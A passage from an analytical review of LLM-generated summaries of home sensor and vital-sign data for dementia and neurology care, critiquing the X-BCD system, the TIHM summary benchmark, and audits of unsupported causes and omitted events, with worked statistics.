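cost of period 1 + … + cost of period (*m* + 1) + *βm*.

The cost of a period is the sum of the squared distances between its days and its average day. An extra change point can only reduce these costs, so without the last term the system would cut the record into as many pieces as it could. That term adds a fixed penalty *β* for each change point. The system finds the dates with PELT, an algorithm that Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. According to *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018), PELT finds the exact minimum far faster than trying each number of change points in turn.

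Civitarese and Bettini set *β* at 60. Suppose a woman sleeps 7 hours a night on average for 180 nights and then 6 hours for the next 180, with a standard deviation of 1 hour over the whole record. If the 360 nights are treated as one period, their squared differences from the average add up to 360. Splitting the record at the drop gives each half its own average, half an hour from the overall one, and reduces that sum by 360 × 0.5² = 90. The reduction is greater than *β*, so X-BCD reports a change. If her sleep had fallen by only half an hour, with the same standard deviation, the reduction would have been 360 × 0.25² = 22.5, and X-BCD would have reported nothing unless other features had changed too. The smallest drop in sleep it could detect on its own in this record is about 49 minutes.

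A second setting requires every period to last at least 90 days. The clinicians suggested this minimum so that the system would pick out lasting changes, but it also prevents two bad months after a fall from appearing as a separate period.

These two settings determine which changes the LLM receives, so even a perfectly faithful description would not mention a change that fell below the threshold. Civitarese and Bettini chose *β* from a range in which the number of detected changes stayed about the same. This shows that the results don't depend on the exact value, but it doesn't show that 49 minutes is the smallest loss of sleep that would matter to a neurologist.

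### Sorting days into routines

A weekly average can miss a change in routine. For example, someone who starts sleeping less at weekends and more on weekdays may have the same average as before. X-BCD therefore groups similar days within each period, using a standard clustering method that leaves unusual days ungrouped. It treats each group as a routine and describes it by its average, its spread and its share of the days.

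The system then compares every routine before the change point with every routine after it. It links two routines if their similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5. The number of links determines the label.

| Label | Links between the two periods |
|---|---|
| Stable | One old routine matches one new routine, with little difference |
| Drifting | One old routine matches one new routine, with a larger difference |
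| New | No old routine matches |
| Lost | No new routine matches |
| Split | One old routine matches two or more new ones |
| Merged | Two or more old routines match one new one |

X-BCD uses a drift score to distinguish "stable" routines from "drifting" ones, which score 0.25 or more. The score is the average of the differences in the routine's typical day, its share of days and its spread.

Civitarese and Bettini illustrate a merge with a person who keeps later hours at weekends until the weekend nights fall into line with the weekday ones. Suppose this person sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. on weekdays and from 12.30 to 8.30 a.m. at weekends, and each time varies with a standard deviation of half an hour. After the change point, the person sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. every night. The published similarity formula is

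similarity = 0.7 × exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²) + 0.3 × *v*,

where *d* is the distance between the two average days, *s* is the typical spread and *v* measures how well the spreads agree, with a maximum of 1. The old weekday routine and the new routine are identical, so their similarity is 1. For the old weekend routine, both times differ by 1.5 hours, which gives *d*² = 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. With *s*² = 0.25, the first term is almost zero, and the similarity is 0.3 even if the spreads agree perfectly.

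So the weekend routine has no link to the new one, and X-BCD would label it lost rather than label the change a merge. The weekday routine would count as stable, because its share of days has risen only from 5/7 to 1 and its drift score is about 0.1. This calculation uses plain hours, without the marker that X-BCD attaches to weekend days, but the marker would put the old weekend routine even further from the new one. A merge requires old routines that vary enough from day to day to overlap with the routine that replaces them. Merges and splits were rare in the Milan data, which Civitarese and Bettini attribute to the small set of closely related features in each analysis.

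The label matters because it determines the wording. The same nights could be described as the loss of a patient's weekend routine, which may worry a neurologist, or as the patient now keeping the same hours all week, which probably would not.

### From routines to text

The simplest way to produce the text would be to ask an LLM to explain each routine from its average features and label. Civitarese and Bettini found that the model then wrote about clusters, patterns and drift, even when the prompt told it not to. It probably reused the algorithm's labels because the rest of the input was averages in seconds and percentages, which gave it no other words for what the patient did.

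X-BCD therefore prompts the LLM twice. The first prompt contains the average values of one routine, a plain description of each feature (such as the total number of steps taken in a day), and the number of days the routine covers. It instructs the LLM to write a short description of the routine without inferring anything beyond the numbers.

A program then inserts these descriptions into fixed templates. The template for a lost routine gives the routine's share of days and its description in the earlier period, followed by the sentence "This routine is no longer observable in the observation period." The second prompt contains the completed templates and instructs the model to write three parts covering the overall trend, the detail of each habit and the possible implications.

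The templates are a form of grounding because the program, not the LLM, supplies the label and the number of days. A clinician who doubts a sentence can in principle trace it back to the routine and then to the days in the group. The main weakness is the first description, because the second prompt contains no original values to check it against, so a wrong number in the description passes into the final text.

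The model is MedGemma 27B, an LLM trained further on medical material. It runs on a server in the laboratory because privacy rules barred the researchers from sending patients' data to an outside company. They tried several other models that could run locally and judged MedGemma's explanations the best.

One published example describes an overall fall in a patient's steps and stairs climbed. The detailed part reports that the main weekday routine, which had covered about 69% of days, is gone. Sunday steps have fallen from about 6,700 to 4,100, and there are three new routines of about 3,900, 2,300 and 2,500 steps a day. The final part suggests a "simplification or fragmentation" of daily activity and possible changes in the patient's ability to keep up habits.

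This text contains many figures but omits the most useful one, the number of steps in the weekday routine that disappeared, so a reader can't tell how much the patient's typical day has changed. It also gives no date for the change. The new routines cover 23%, 8% and 15% of days, and a Sunday routine can cover at most one day in seven, so about 40% of the days after the change have no description. These days may have fitted no routine, or the LLM may have left a routine out. A neurologist would want to know which, since days without any routine could be the most important finding.

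Requesting possible implications also encourages the model to claim more than the data support. The prompt instructs it to consider whether the changes fit resilience or compensation, simplification, or a breakdown of routine. These all explain the changes by how the patient is coping, and the list omits other causes, such as a holiday, a cold month or the patient not wearing the watch. The prompt does require cautious language and forbids definite conclusions about the patient's health, but adding "may suggest" to a guess doesn't add evidence for it.

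### The neurologists' check

Civitarese and Bettini asked the neurologists on the study team to review a random selection of descriptions from both groups of patients. The neurologists knew which patient each description was about and could look at that person's sensor data on a dashboard. They judged whether each description was supported by the data, clear, and useful.

They found that the data supported the described changes in every case. They liked the parts on the overall trend and possible implications, which they considered concise and suitable for a clinician with little time. They found the detailed part accurate but too technical, and better suited to an engineer.

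Access to the dashboard strengthens the check, but Civitarese and Bettini do not state how many descriptions or neurologists were involved. They report one verdict for the whole team, so nobody can calculate inter-rater agreement. They also describe the check as limited and preliminary.

The neurologists were also collaborators. Clinicians in SERENADE helped choose the behaviours to monitor, and the X-BCD team consulted them again about which ones to analyse. This involvement gives them the knowledge to judge the texts, but also a reason to hope the system works. Specialists from another hospital would have been more independent.

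The neurologists started from the text and looked for support in the data, so they were unlikely to notice omissions. In the activity example, every sentence could pass their check even though the text left out 40% of the days.

The part of the explanation that clinicians found too detailed contains nearly all the statements that a reader can check against the data, and one of the parts they liked consists of interpretation. Civitarese and Bettini plan to simplify the detailed part. If they cut too much, clinicians will have a fluent hypothesis without the evidence for it. A link to the details, as clinicians have requested for other monitoring summaries, would shorten the text and keep the evidence available.

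Earlier work by the same group gives a reason for caution about texts that readers like. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025) compared LLM-written explanations of why a classifier had recognised a certain activity with explanations produced by simple rules. In two surveys with more than 200 participants, people preferred the LLM's explanations, although both kinds used the same sensor events.

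Some of those explanations had no support in the data. One person was watching television, but the classifier labelled the activity "taking medicines". The rule-based text listed hand gestures and presence in the dining room. The LLM added that the person was probably handling something "such as a medicine bottle or a pill", although no sensor had recorded either. Its prompt included an instruction not to add inferences without direct support in the data. X-BCD's prompt has similar instructions, which alone are weak evidence that its texts are faithful to the data.

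### How much zero errors can prove

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the neurologists reviewed 20 descriptions. If a share *p* of all descriptions contains an error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest error rate that still gives a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

A system that makes no errors on 20 cases could therefore still make errors in about 14% of descriptions, or one in seven. This is the upper 95% confidence bound, which falls slowly as the sample grows.

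| Descriptions reviewed, all without error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The true error rate may well be far below the bound. We would expect zero errors in 20 from an excellent system, but a mediocre one would also achieve this fairly often.

The calculation assumes that the neurologists notice every error. If they noticed only half, the bound for 20 cases would double to 28%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who study the harms of treatments, similarly advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the search was as well as how many patients it covered.

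Civitarese and Bettini could have measured this by planting false descriptions among the real ones and counting how many the neurologists caught. For example, they could have changed "decreased" to "increased" in some texts, or attached one patient's description to another patient's data. Without planted errors, we can't tell whether a reviewer who approves every description has checked them carefully.

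*An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) reports a similar result for LLM summaries that older adults might share with their families. A researcher checked every fact in the summaries of four days against the raw sensor data from one person's home and found none that were objectively incorrect. This check was more thorough than the one in Milan because it covered each fact separately. But if the four days had been a random sample, the upper bound on the share of days with an error would still be 53%. The researchers chose the days for variety and used the summaries mainly to start discussion in interviews, and four days are enough for that purpose.

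### A night with too many hours

Arithmetic can find errors that a general review may miss. Civitarese and Bettini print a sample of the first-step text, a description of one patient's usual weekday sleep. It contains these figures:

| Figure in the description | Hours |
|---|---|
| Light sleep | 3.66 |
| REM sleep | 1.77 |
| Deep sleep | 4.34 |
| *Sum of the three stages* | *9.77* |
| Total time asleep | 8.00 |
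| Time awake during the night | 0.74 |
| Total time in bed | 8.75 |

The total time asleep and the time awake add up to the time in bed, apart from rounding. But the three sleep stages add up to 9.77 hours, nearly two hours more than the patient slept and one hour more than the patient spent in bed.

The mat gives each minute of the night a single label, so the stages should add up to the time asleep. This should also hold for averages over many nights, if they cover the same nights. Light and deep sleep alone add up to exactly 8.00 hours, and the excess is exactly the REM figure. The light or deep figure may already include REM sleep. The paper does not include the values the LLM received, so the mistake could have arisen in the model or in the calculation before it.

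This affects how much can be concluded from the neurologists' approval. If the mistake arose before the LLM, the dashboard might show the same wrong value, and a reviewer would find that the text and data agree. A program that adds three numbers and compares the sum with a fourth would catch the mistake wherever it arose. Civitarese and Bettini suggest automatic fact-checking for future versions. The neurologists may not have reviewed this description, but the developers chose it for publication, and it still contains the error.

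The figure for deep sleep, 54% of the time asleep, is also medically implausible. Ravindran, della Monica and colleagues (2023) recorded 35 older adults in a sleep laboratory for *Three Contactless Sleep Technologies Compared With Actigraphy and Polysomnography*. Deep sleep made up 20% of the participants' sleep on average and never more than 37%.

The same study tested the type of mat used in Milan against polysomnography, a full laboratory recording that includes brain waves. The mat overestimated total sleep by an average of two hours and deep sleep by 65 minutes. Participants slept badly in the unfamiliar bed, which made the test harder. At home, the mat did better on some measures. *Contactless and longitudinal monitoring of nocturnal sleep and daytime naps* compared it with a wrist monitor and a sleep diary in older adults. The mat accurately recorded when they went to bed and got up,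 but it still overestimated their sleep by about 93 minutes a night.

*Evaluation of a Contactless Sleep Monitoring Device for Sleep Stage Detection* (Stefanos, de Laboulaye and colleagues, 2026) reports better figures. Withings, the mat's manufacturer, carried out the study in the homes of 117 mostly healthy adults with an average age of 40. The mat overestimated total sleep by only 20 minutes, but it assigned the right sleep stage 63% of the time and underestimated deep sleep by 46 minutes. In the older group, it had overestimated deep sleep.

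X-BCD compares patients with their own past, so a constant error would do little harm. If the mat always adds an hour, the difference between spring and autumn is still correct. But each of these studies compared the mat with a reference for two weeks at most, so none can show whether its error stays constant over a year or changes as a patient's sleep becomes more broken. This uncertainty matters most for sleep stages, which Civitarese and Bettini list with cooking as especially useful for telling the two groups of patients apart. Descriptions of bedtimes are based on more reliable measurements.

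### More change, with opposite meanings

X-BCD found more change points in the sleep of patients without a neurodegenerative disease than in the sleep of those with one. Civitarese and Bettini interpret these changes as a sign of healthy flexibility, and the steadier sleep of the neurodegenerative group as a loss of it. For steps and stairs, where the neurodegenerative group had more change points, they interpret the changes as disruption that forces patients to reorganise their days, and the other group's steadier walking as a sign of preserved control.

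Each interpretation is reasonable, and sleep may well differ from walking. But together they mean that no result could have counted against the theory, because both frequent change and stability can be good or bad. The numbers are also very small. Only one patient in the group without neurodegenerative disease had any change in cooking, so the size of cooking changes in that group is based on one person. Civitarese and Bettini present all these comparisons as hypotheses and do not claim that the comparisons can diagnose anyone.

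This ambiguity also affects the text for clinicians. The LLM has to relate each change to resilience, simplification or a breakdown of routine, although specialists with access to the whole dataset interpret similar changes in opposite ways. It has no information that would show which interpretation fits a particular patient, so its choice may depend on which wording it is most likely to generate. Researchers who audited texts about phone and wearable data have measured how often LLMs give unsupported causes.

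In a fair test, the researchers would choose their interpretation before seeing the outcomes. For example, they could predict that patients with more changes in sleep will decline more slowly. SERENADE's clinicians reassess every patient every six months, so the researchers could check the prediction against those reassessments.

### Winter, holidays and missing data

Civitarese and Bettini acknowledge that many detected changes may be unrelated to the patient's cognition. Travel, the season, a faulty sensor or wearing the watch less often can all cause such changes.

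The clinicians in SERENADE raised seasonality as a problem early on, since people go out less in winter. The 90-day minimum does not remove this effect, because a winter also lasts about 90 days. Comparing one winter with the next would help, but some patients have only 12 months of data, which cover each season just once, so the system cannot distinguish a winter habit from the start of a decline in these patients.

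Missing data are common too. Civitarese and colleagues report frequent sensor and network failures, some of which required a technician to visit the home. One patient found the mat under the mattress, could not remember what it was and unplugged it. Forgetfulness is part of the condition under study, so such gaps may become more frequent as a patient gets worse. A summary could report missing data in one sentence, such as "The mat recorded 61 of the last 90 nights." The X-BCD examples contain no such sentence, though Civitarese and Bettini plan to add information on sensor failures, wearing time, travel and weather.

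They also accept that the LLM may produce unsupported statements despite the templates and the two prompts. Besides automatic fact-checking, they suggest separate LLM agents to interpret the changes, verify the numbers and look for contradictions. So far, X-BCD works only on completed records. It can help a neurologist review the past year before a visit, but it cannot raise an alert while a change is happening.

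Another limit comes from analysing each type of behaviour separately. *The SERENADE project* describes a patient, called Alice, whose hob heated up less often at lunchtime. From the cooking data alone, a text would report that she was cooking less, and an LLM with X-BCD's instructions might well suggest that her routine was becoming simpler. At the clinicians' suggestion, the researchers also checked the sensor on her front door and found that she had started going out more often at lunchtime, so she may have been eating in restaurants or buying ready-made food. She could have been coping with a task that had become difficult, or leading a more sociable life, and asking her would be the quickest way to find out.

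## Daily summaries in dementia care: counting the events that were missed

In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, published in March 2026, Shukla, Yuan and colleagues evaluated summaries that each describe one day in the life of a person with dementia. They took a list of each day's events and counted how many the summary mentioned. Omissions were hard to notice in X-BCD's evaluation because its reviewers started from the text.

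### The TIHM homes

The data come from Technology Integrated Health Management (TIHM), a British project that monitors people with dementia at home. In *TIHM*, Palermo, Chen and colleagues (2023) published records from 56 people, who took part for an average of 50 days each, for a total of 2,803 patient-days.

Motion and door sensors recorded movement around the home. Participants or their carers also measured blood pressure, pulse, temperature and weight, usually once a day. A mat under the mattress recorded sleep, but only 17 people have sleep data. Most participants (41 of 56) lived with a partner. Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection* that the motion sensors can't tell who moved. A sentence such as "He was in the kitchen at 3 a.m." may therefore be based on his wife's movements.

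When software raised an alert, a monitoring team contacted the household to check whether something had happened. For agitation, they asked the carer. The dataset includes confirmed alerts for 49 people.

### From readings to a score

Shukla and colleagues held out 100 patient-days for testing and used fixed rules to list the events on each day. An abnormality is a vital sign outside set limits, such as a heart rate under 50 or over 90 bpm. A duration event is a vital sign that stays outside its limits for at least 30 minutes. They then calculated three percentages:

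- abnormality recall = abnormalities the summary mentions / abnormalities on the list
- duration recall = duration events the summary mentions / duration events on the list
- coverage = types of measurement the summary mentions / types recorded that day

Suppose a man's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures) is 162 mmHg at 9:00, 158 at 9:20 and 155 at 9:40. The upper limit is 140, so he has one abnormality and one duration event. His heart rate is 94 bpm, a second abnormality. His temperature is normal, and the motion sensors show an ordinary day. An LLM writes:

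> His systolic blood pressure was high this morning and his temperature was normal. He spent most of the day in the living room.

The summary mentions one of two abnormalities, so abnormality recall is 50%. It doesn't mention that the high blood pressure persisted, so duration recall is 0%. It covers blood pressure, temperature and movement but not heart rate, so coverage is 75%.

A mention counts only if the text names the vital sign and explicitly marks it as abnormal, with a phrase such as "high blood pressure" or "outside normal range". "His systolic blood pressure reached 162" would not count, although any doctor would recognise the reading as high. The rule can therefore make recall look lower than it is.

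Abnormality recall can also give a summary too much credit. On one real day, a patient's systolic pressure peaked at 188 mmHg at 14:36 and was still 178 at 17:55. The LLM reported abnormally high pressure between 13:00 and 13:30, with a peak of 150. Shukla and colleagues present this as a failure, but the summary would get full credit because the formula for abnormality recall counts only whether the event is mentioned.

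### Numbers, statistics and plots

The LLMs received each day's data as the raw readings in text, as summary statistics (such as the mean and maximum of each vital sign) with markers for abnormal values, or as plots with the limits drawn on them.

| Input | Model | Abnormality recall | Duration recall | Coverage | SummaC | AlignScore | Clarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 46.4% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.27 |
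| Raw numbers | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 41.4% | 0.57 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0% | 31.5% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1% | 0% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 0% | 99.3% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 40% | 94.2% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-12B | 27.1% | 20% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
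| Statistics | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 60% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

The improvement from raw numbers to statistics is the most secure result because the same four models were tested on both, but some of it probably comes from a change in the instructions rather than the form of the data. The statistics prompt listed the limits and included an instruction to label anything outside them "Abnormally High" or "Abnormally Low". The raw-data prompt included an instruction to report trends, spikes and dips but gave no limits, so nothing in it indicated that a heart rate of 92 counted as an event in the benchmark.

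Recall is still low with statistics. The prompt included the limits and the input marked abnormal values, yet the best of these models mentioned just over a third of the abnormalities.

Some summaries wrongly described abnormal readings as normal. For one patient with a systolic pressure of 177 mmHg, the summary read, "Blood pressure remained within normal limits." This is worse than not mentioning blood pressure, because it gives a nurse a reason not to look at the chart.

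### Clear writing and missing events

An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored clarity based on coherence, readability and professional tone. It gave Llama-3-8B 4.00 both when the model received raw numbers and when it received statistics, although its summaries included none of the abnormalities in the first case and a third in the second. Across the nine rows of the table, the correlation between clarity and abnormality recall is 0.00. Clarity depended mainly on which model wrote the text. Both Llama models scored above 3 and both Gemma models below 2, whatever data they received.

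SummaC and AlignScore use trained models to estimate whether a source, here a table of the day's data, supports a summary. SummaC has almost no correlation with abnormality recall (0.07). AlignScore has a negative correlation (−0.47), but it shrinks to −0.14 without the plot system, so it comes mainly from that one system.

A consistency score measures only the statements a summary makes, so it does not reflect omitted events. The same limitation applies to the factual accuracies of 91.49% and 87.93% that *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* cites for the two systems it builds on.

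The plot system's low consistency scores may also be partly an artefact. Gemini saw one vital sign per image and was instructed to state that no activity or sleep data were available if the image showed none. The source table could well contain those data, in which case the statement would lower the summary's consistency score.

### Were plots the reason for the higher recall?

The experiment by Shukla and colleagues can't show whether plots work better than text, because it tested no model on both. They conclude that plots gave the strongest results, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro received plots, and it is a much stronger model than the small open ones that received text.

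The prompt for the plots also helped with the scoring. It required Gemini to complete one of three set sentences for each vital sign, such as "{signal} was Abnormally High (value: X.X)", with the vital sign's name in place of "{signal}". These sentences contain exactly what the matching rule checks for. They also guarantee that the summary names every vital sign with a plot, which largely explains the 100% coverage.

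The number of events is also small. Every duration recall in the table is a multiple of 20%, as it would be if the 100 days contained only five duration events. So few is plausible, because a vital sign measured once a day can't be shown to stay high for half an hour. A system that finds only 55% of such events would still find all five about 5% of the time.

The abnormality recalls of 2.1%, 18.8%, 27.1% and 33.3% match 1, 9, 13 and 16 events out of 48. No whole number out of 48 gives 36.7% or 45.7%, so the two best systems may have been tested on a different set of events, or their scores may have been calculated differently. If there were about 48 events, the 95% confidence interval for the plot system is roughly 32% to 60%, which includes the best result with statistics. Gemma-3-27B has identical coverage and SummaC scores in two conditions, which may be a copying error.

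The table also doesn't report false alarms. Shukla and colleagues describe flagging any claim that matches no event as a hallucination, but they don't report how often this happened. A summary that listed every vital sign as both abnormally high and abnormally low would have an abnormality recall of 100%. Without a rate of unsupported statements alongside recall, a developer can't tell whether a system has become better at finding events or just labels more readings abnormal.

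### The same model with numbers and with charts

Fairer comparisons give one model the same data as numbers and as charts. *ViSTA* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,200 multiple-choice questions about intensive-care patients. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 90.5% correctly from numbers and 84.2% from charts. GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, scored 80.3% and 74.1%. Three small Qwen models without extra training also did better with numbers, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

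These results make it unlikely that plots are always better, and they show that near-zero recall from raw numbers isn't a permanent limit of LLMs. However, each question about an abnormal reading specified which vital sign to examine and which limit to apply. Writing a daily summary is harder because the writer has to notice the event without being told what to look for.

Other comparisons of plots and numbers have mixed results. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), most models did better with a plot than with numbers when matching descriptions to data, and adding the numbers to the plot often made their results worse. *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (2026) found that all three models did better with tables than with plots when the task concerned changes over time. Claude's score, for instance, rose from 30.3% to 52.8%. Two of the three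 did better with plots when the task depended on the shape of a spectrum. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) also concludes that the best form depends on the question. A reasonable guess is that a plot helps a model see a slow decline over the day, while numbers help it report that the pressure was 188 at 14:36. A developer would have to test both forms with the model the service will use.

A correct answer may also have little to do with the patient's data. *CLIR-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the set of intensive-care questions on which Gao and colleagues modelled theirs. The best model tested on it scored 50.2%, and Gemma-3-27B, also in the dementia benchmark, scored 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. When Nie, Liu and colleagues asked models to cite the readings behind an answer, many correct answers came with the wrong readings. When they edited the decisive readings so that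 a different answer became correct, the models they tested this way switched to the new answer only about 1% of the time on average.

### Whose limits?

The benchmark's events come from standard reference ranges, and no clinician judged whether a given reading mattered for that patient. TIHM's own alert limits for blood pressure were much wider. Mou and colleagues reused the TIHM data to look for signs of delirium and applied a third set of limits, from an early-warning score that adds points for worrying vital signs.

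| Vital sign | Event in the benchmark | Alert in TIHM | Points on the early-warning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Under 90 or over 140 | Under 80 or over 190 | 110 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse (bpm) | Under 50 or over 90 | Under 55 or over 100 | 50 or less, 91 or more |
| Temperature (°C) | Under 35.0 or over 37.5 | Under 35 or over 37.6 | 36 or less, over 38 |

Shukla and colleagues print two failures, which involve systolic pressures of 177 and 188. Neither reading would have triggered an alert in the service that collected the data or scored any points on the early-warning score. The summary that called 177 normal was still wrong, and a doctor reviewing someone's blood-pressure tablets would want to know about the reading. But a nurse deciding whom to phone today might reasonably accept a summary that left it out. Conversely, TIHM would raise an alert for a pulse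 of 52, but the benchmark would ignore it.

The rules that Shukla and colleagues state also cover only vital signs. In dementia care, a night of wandering or an episode of agitation may matter more than a heart rate of 92. A future benchmark could use the alerts that the TIHM team confirmed with patients and carers, which would bring the list of events closer to human judgement. It would still miss any event that triggered no alert.

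### When a person contradicts the sensors

A home-monitoring system may also receive messages from patients and carers, and these can conflict with the sensor data. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, tested how LLMs handle such conflicts. They wrote 252 cases in which the sensor data supported the correct answer and a user's statement supported a wrong one. They gave these cases to four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, and each model had to choose from four answers.

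| Form of the sensor data | Followed the user | Followed the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Movement measurements, as bare numbers | 90–100% | 0–2% |
| Log of motion and door sensors at home | 63–92% | 8–38% |
| Labelled health figures with the person's baseline | 0–15% | 5–55% |

An example of the third form is "Resting HR: 95 bpm, baseline: 65 bpm". With figures like these, the models' answers mostly stopped following the user's account, but they didn't reliably follow the sensor data either. In 83% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B chose an answer that neither source supported.

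Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models mainly fail to use bare numbers, rather than assessing the sensor data and rejecting it. Two of the models chose the right answer only 29% to 41% of the time when given sensor data without a user's statement, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that can't interpret accelerometer readings will naturally rely on the user's statement. The study used invented sensor data and template statements, and did not include the strongest commercial models.

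In dementia care, a man who has forgotten a bad night may tell the system that he slept well, and a summary based only on his word would hide the problem. The sensor data can also be misleading, as when his wife knows that she was the one walking about. A summary should therefore give both accounts and their sources, for example "He reports sleeping well. The mat recorded 4 hours of sleep."

### Computing the events first

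The weak results with raw numbers are a reason to compute the events before writing about them, as BT-45 and X-BCD do. Checking whether 188 is greater than 140 takes one line of code, which gives the same answer every time. Software can also compare the list of events with the finished text to detect omissions before anyone reads the summary.

In the results with statistics, the models left out most of the events they were given, so giving events to an LLM does not ensure that the summary will include them. It is safer for the program to write the essential sentence itself, such as "Systolic pressure peaked at 188 mmHg at 14:36 and was 178 at 17:55," and have the LLM write the rest of the summary around it.

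For a daily check of four vital signs, a fixed program that engineers have tested once is a better choice than code written by an LLM. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for consumers in which an LLM plans an analysis and then writes code to carry it out. Planning first raised its score from 5.3% to 66.5% on checking whether there were enough data. But its code passed only 75.5% of the tests on the first attempt, and 79.0% after up to five rounds of correction.

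Summaries with correct figures can also misinterpret them. Another part of the same system wrote health summaries from wearable data and blood tests for 30 people. Clinicians judged that 15% of these summaries could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm.

The list should include a separate entry for missing data. Coverage counts only the measurements that exist, so a summary gets no credit for reporting that a patient has stopped using the blood-pressure monitor. Such gaps are common in the TIHM data. Mou and colleagues needed a complete day of data that followed a ten-day period with at least half of its data, and only 13 of the 56 people had one. On 14 June 2019, a server failure caused a sharp drop in recorded movement across the homes. A program that checked only for unusual values could falsely report that dozens of people had barely moved, and an LLM could easily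 turn that report into a clear and worrying paragraph.

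## Unusual days in phone and wearable data: an audit of invented causes

A summary can mention every event on a benchmark's list and still invent a reason for one of them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*. They had three LLMs write 14,922 explanations of days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was below that student's usual level. They counted the ways each explanation went beyond the data, a fault they call epistemic overreach.

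### Choosing the unusual days

The data come from three long studies of US college students, which combined automatic sensing, mainly by phone, with repeated questions about mood.

| Dataset | Students | Unusual days | Context in the fullest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 45 | 229 | The student's calendar, classes and deadlines |
| GLOBEM | 237 | 300 | Location and the university calendar |
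| CollegeExperience | 150 | 300 | Location and the university calendar |

Zhu and colleagues compared each day with the student's own recent days:

*z* = (value that day − recent average) / recent standard deviation.

A day counted as unusual if *z* was −1 or lower, which is a mild threshold. If a student's values follow a bell curve, about 16% of days will meet it, or slightly more than one a week. One published case is a night of 6.0 hours' sleep, with a *z* of −1.01. Many such days probably have no particular cause, but every prompt described the day as anomalous and asked what might have contributed to it.

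### Evidence and prompts

Each explanation covered three days, ending with the unusual one. For each one, the model received one of three amounts of evidence. The smallest contained only activity, sleep and any mood reports. The next added signs of contact with other people and devices, such as calls, conversation and phone use. The largest also included the context in the table above. The 829 days, three amounts of evidence, two prompts and three models together give the 14,922 explanations.

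The open prompt asked for an explanation of the day and set few restrictions, but it did include reminders to point out weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. An ordinary user's request without those reminders might produce more overreach than the audit found.

The evidence-bounded prompt turned these reminders into rules. The model had to use only the listed evidence, propose only causes it could trace to the data, acknowledge important gaps, and separate observations from interpretations. When the evidence was limited, it had to use phrases such as "may suggest" or "is consistent with".

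One of the rules is too weak. It forbids claiming that X caused Y "unless both X and Y are observed in the data". A deadline and a bad night's sleep can both be in the data without one causing the other, so a model could follow this rule and still claim a cause that the data don't support.

### Sixteen questions about each text

Zhu and colleagues read 100 of the explanations to find recurring faults, and developed a checklist of 16 yes-or-no items.

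| Group | An item gets a "yes" if the text… |
|---|---|
| Causes | names an unsupported cause; treats something that happened at the same time as a cause; adds a mechanism that nobody observed |
| Missing context | ignores a relevant gap; treats missing data as a sign that all was normal; assumes circumstances that the data do not include |
| Confidence | presents a guess as likely or established; hedges too little; draws a broad conclusion about the person from a few days |
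| Timing | puts events in the wrong order; puts evidence on the wrong day; has a later event contribute to an earlier one; links a cause and effect that do not fit the timeline |
| Diagnosis | infers a health condition; infers a psychological state; makes the day sound more serious than the data justify |

The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by 16.

In one case from StudentLife, a student had almost no recorded activity on 21 April 2013 and slept for 13.86 hours. Llama-3.2-3B, working under the bounded prompt, reported both facts and wrote that the reason could not be determined conclusively. It then offered interpretations anyway. The audit summarises this response without printing it in full, but an invented text of the same kind might read:

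> Activity was very low on 21 April, and the student slept for nearly 14 hours. The reason cannot be determined conclusively. The student had a demanding week, was probably ill and seems prone to overwork.

The first two sentences are fine. In the third, the "demanding week" is a circumstance not found in the data. Illness is both an unsupported cause and an inferred health condition, and "probably" presents the guess as likely. "Prone to overwork" is a broad conclusion from three days. These five items give a score of 5/16, or 0.31. The real response received the same score for the same five items. A stricter reader might add a sixth item for mechanism, because the invented text suggests that hard work made the student ill.

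The score counts the kinds of overreach in a text, so a text with ten unsupported causes can score the same as one with a single unsupported cause. It also doesn't measure usefulness, so a text that only repeats the numbers gets a perfect score of 0.

The checklist also has no item on whether the data are possible. In one GLOBEM case, which the audit classes as poor sleep, the student's recorded sleep is 25.67 hours in a day. GPT-5-nano suggested causes for this anomaly and received a score of 0.375. The published summary of its response doesn't mention any doubt about the figure. The figure is most likely a data error, which a program could catch by rejecting any day with more than 24 hours of sleep.

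### What the models added

| Dataset | Mean score, open prompt | Mean score, bounded prompt | Reduction |
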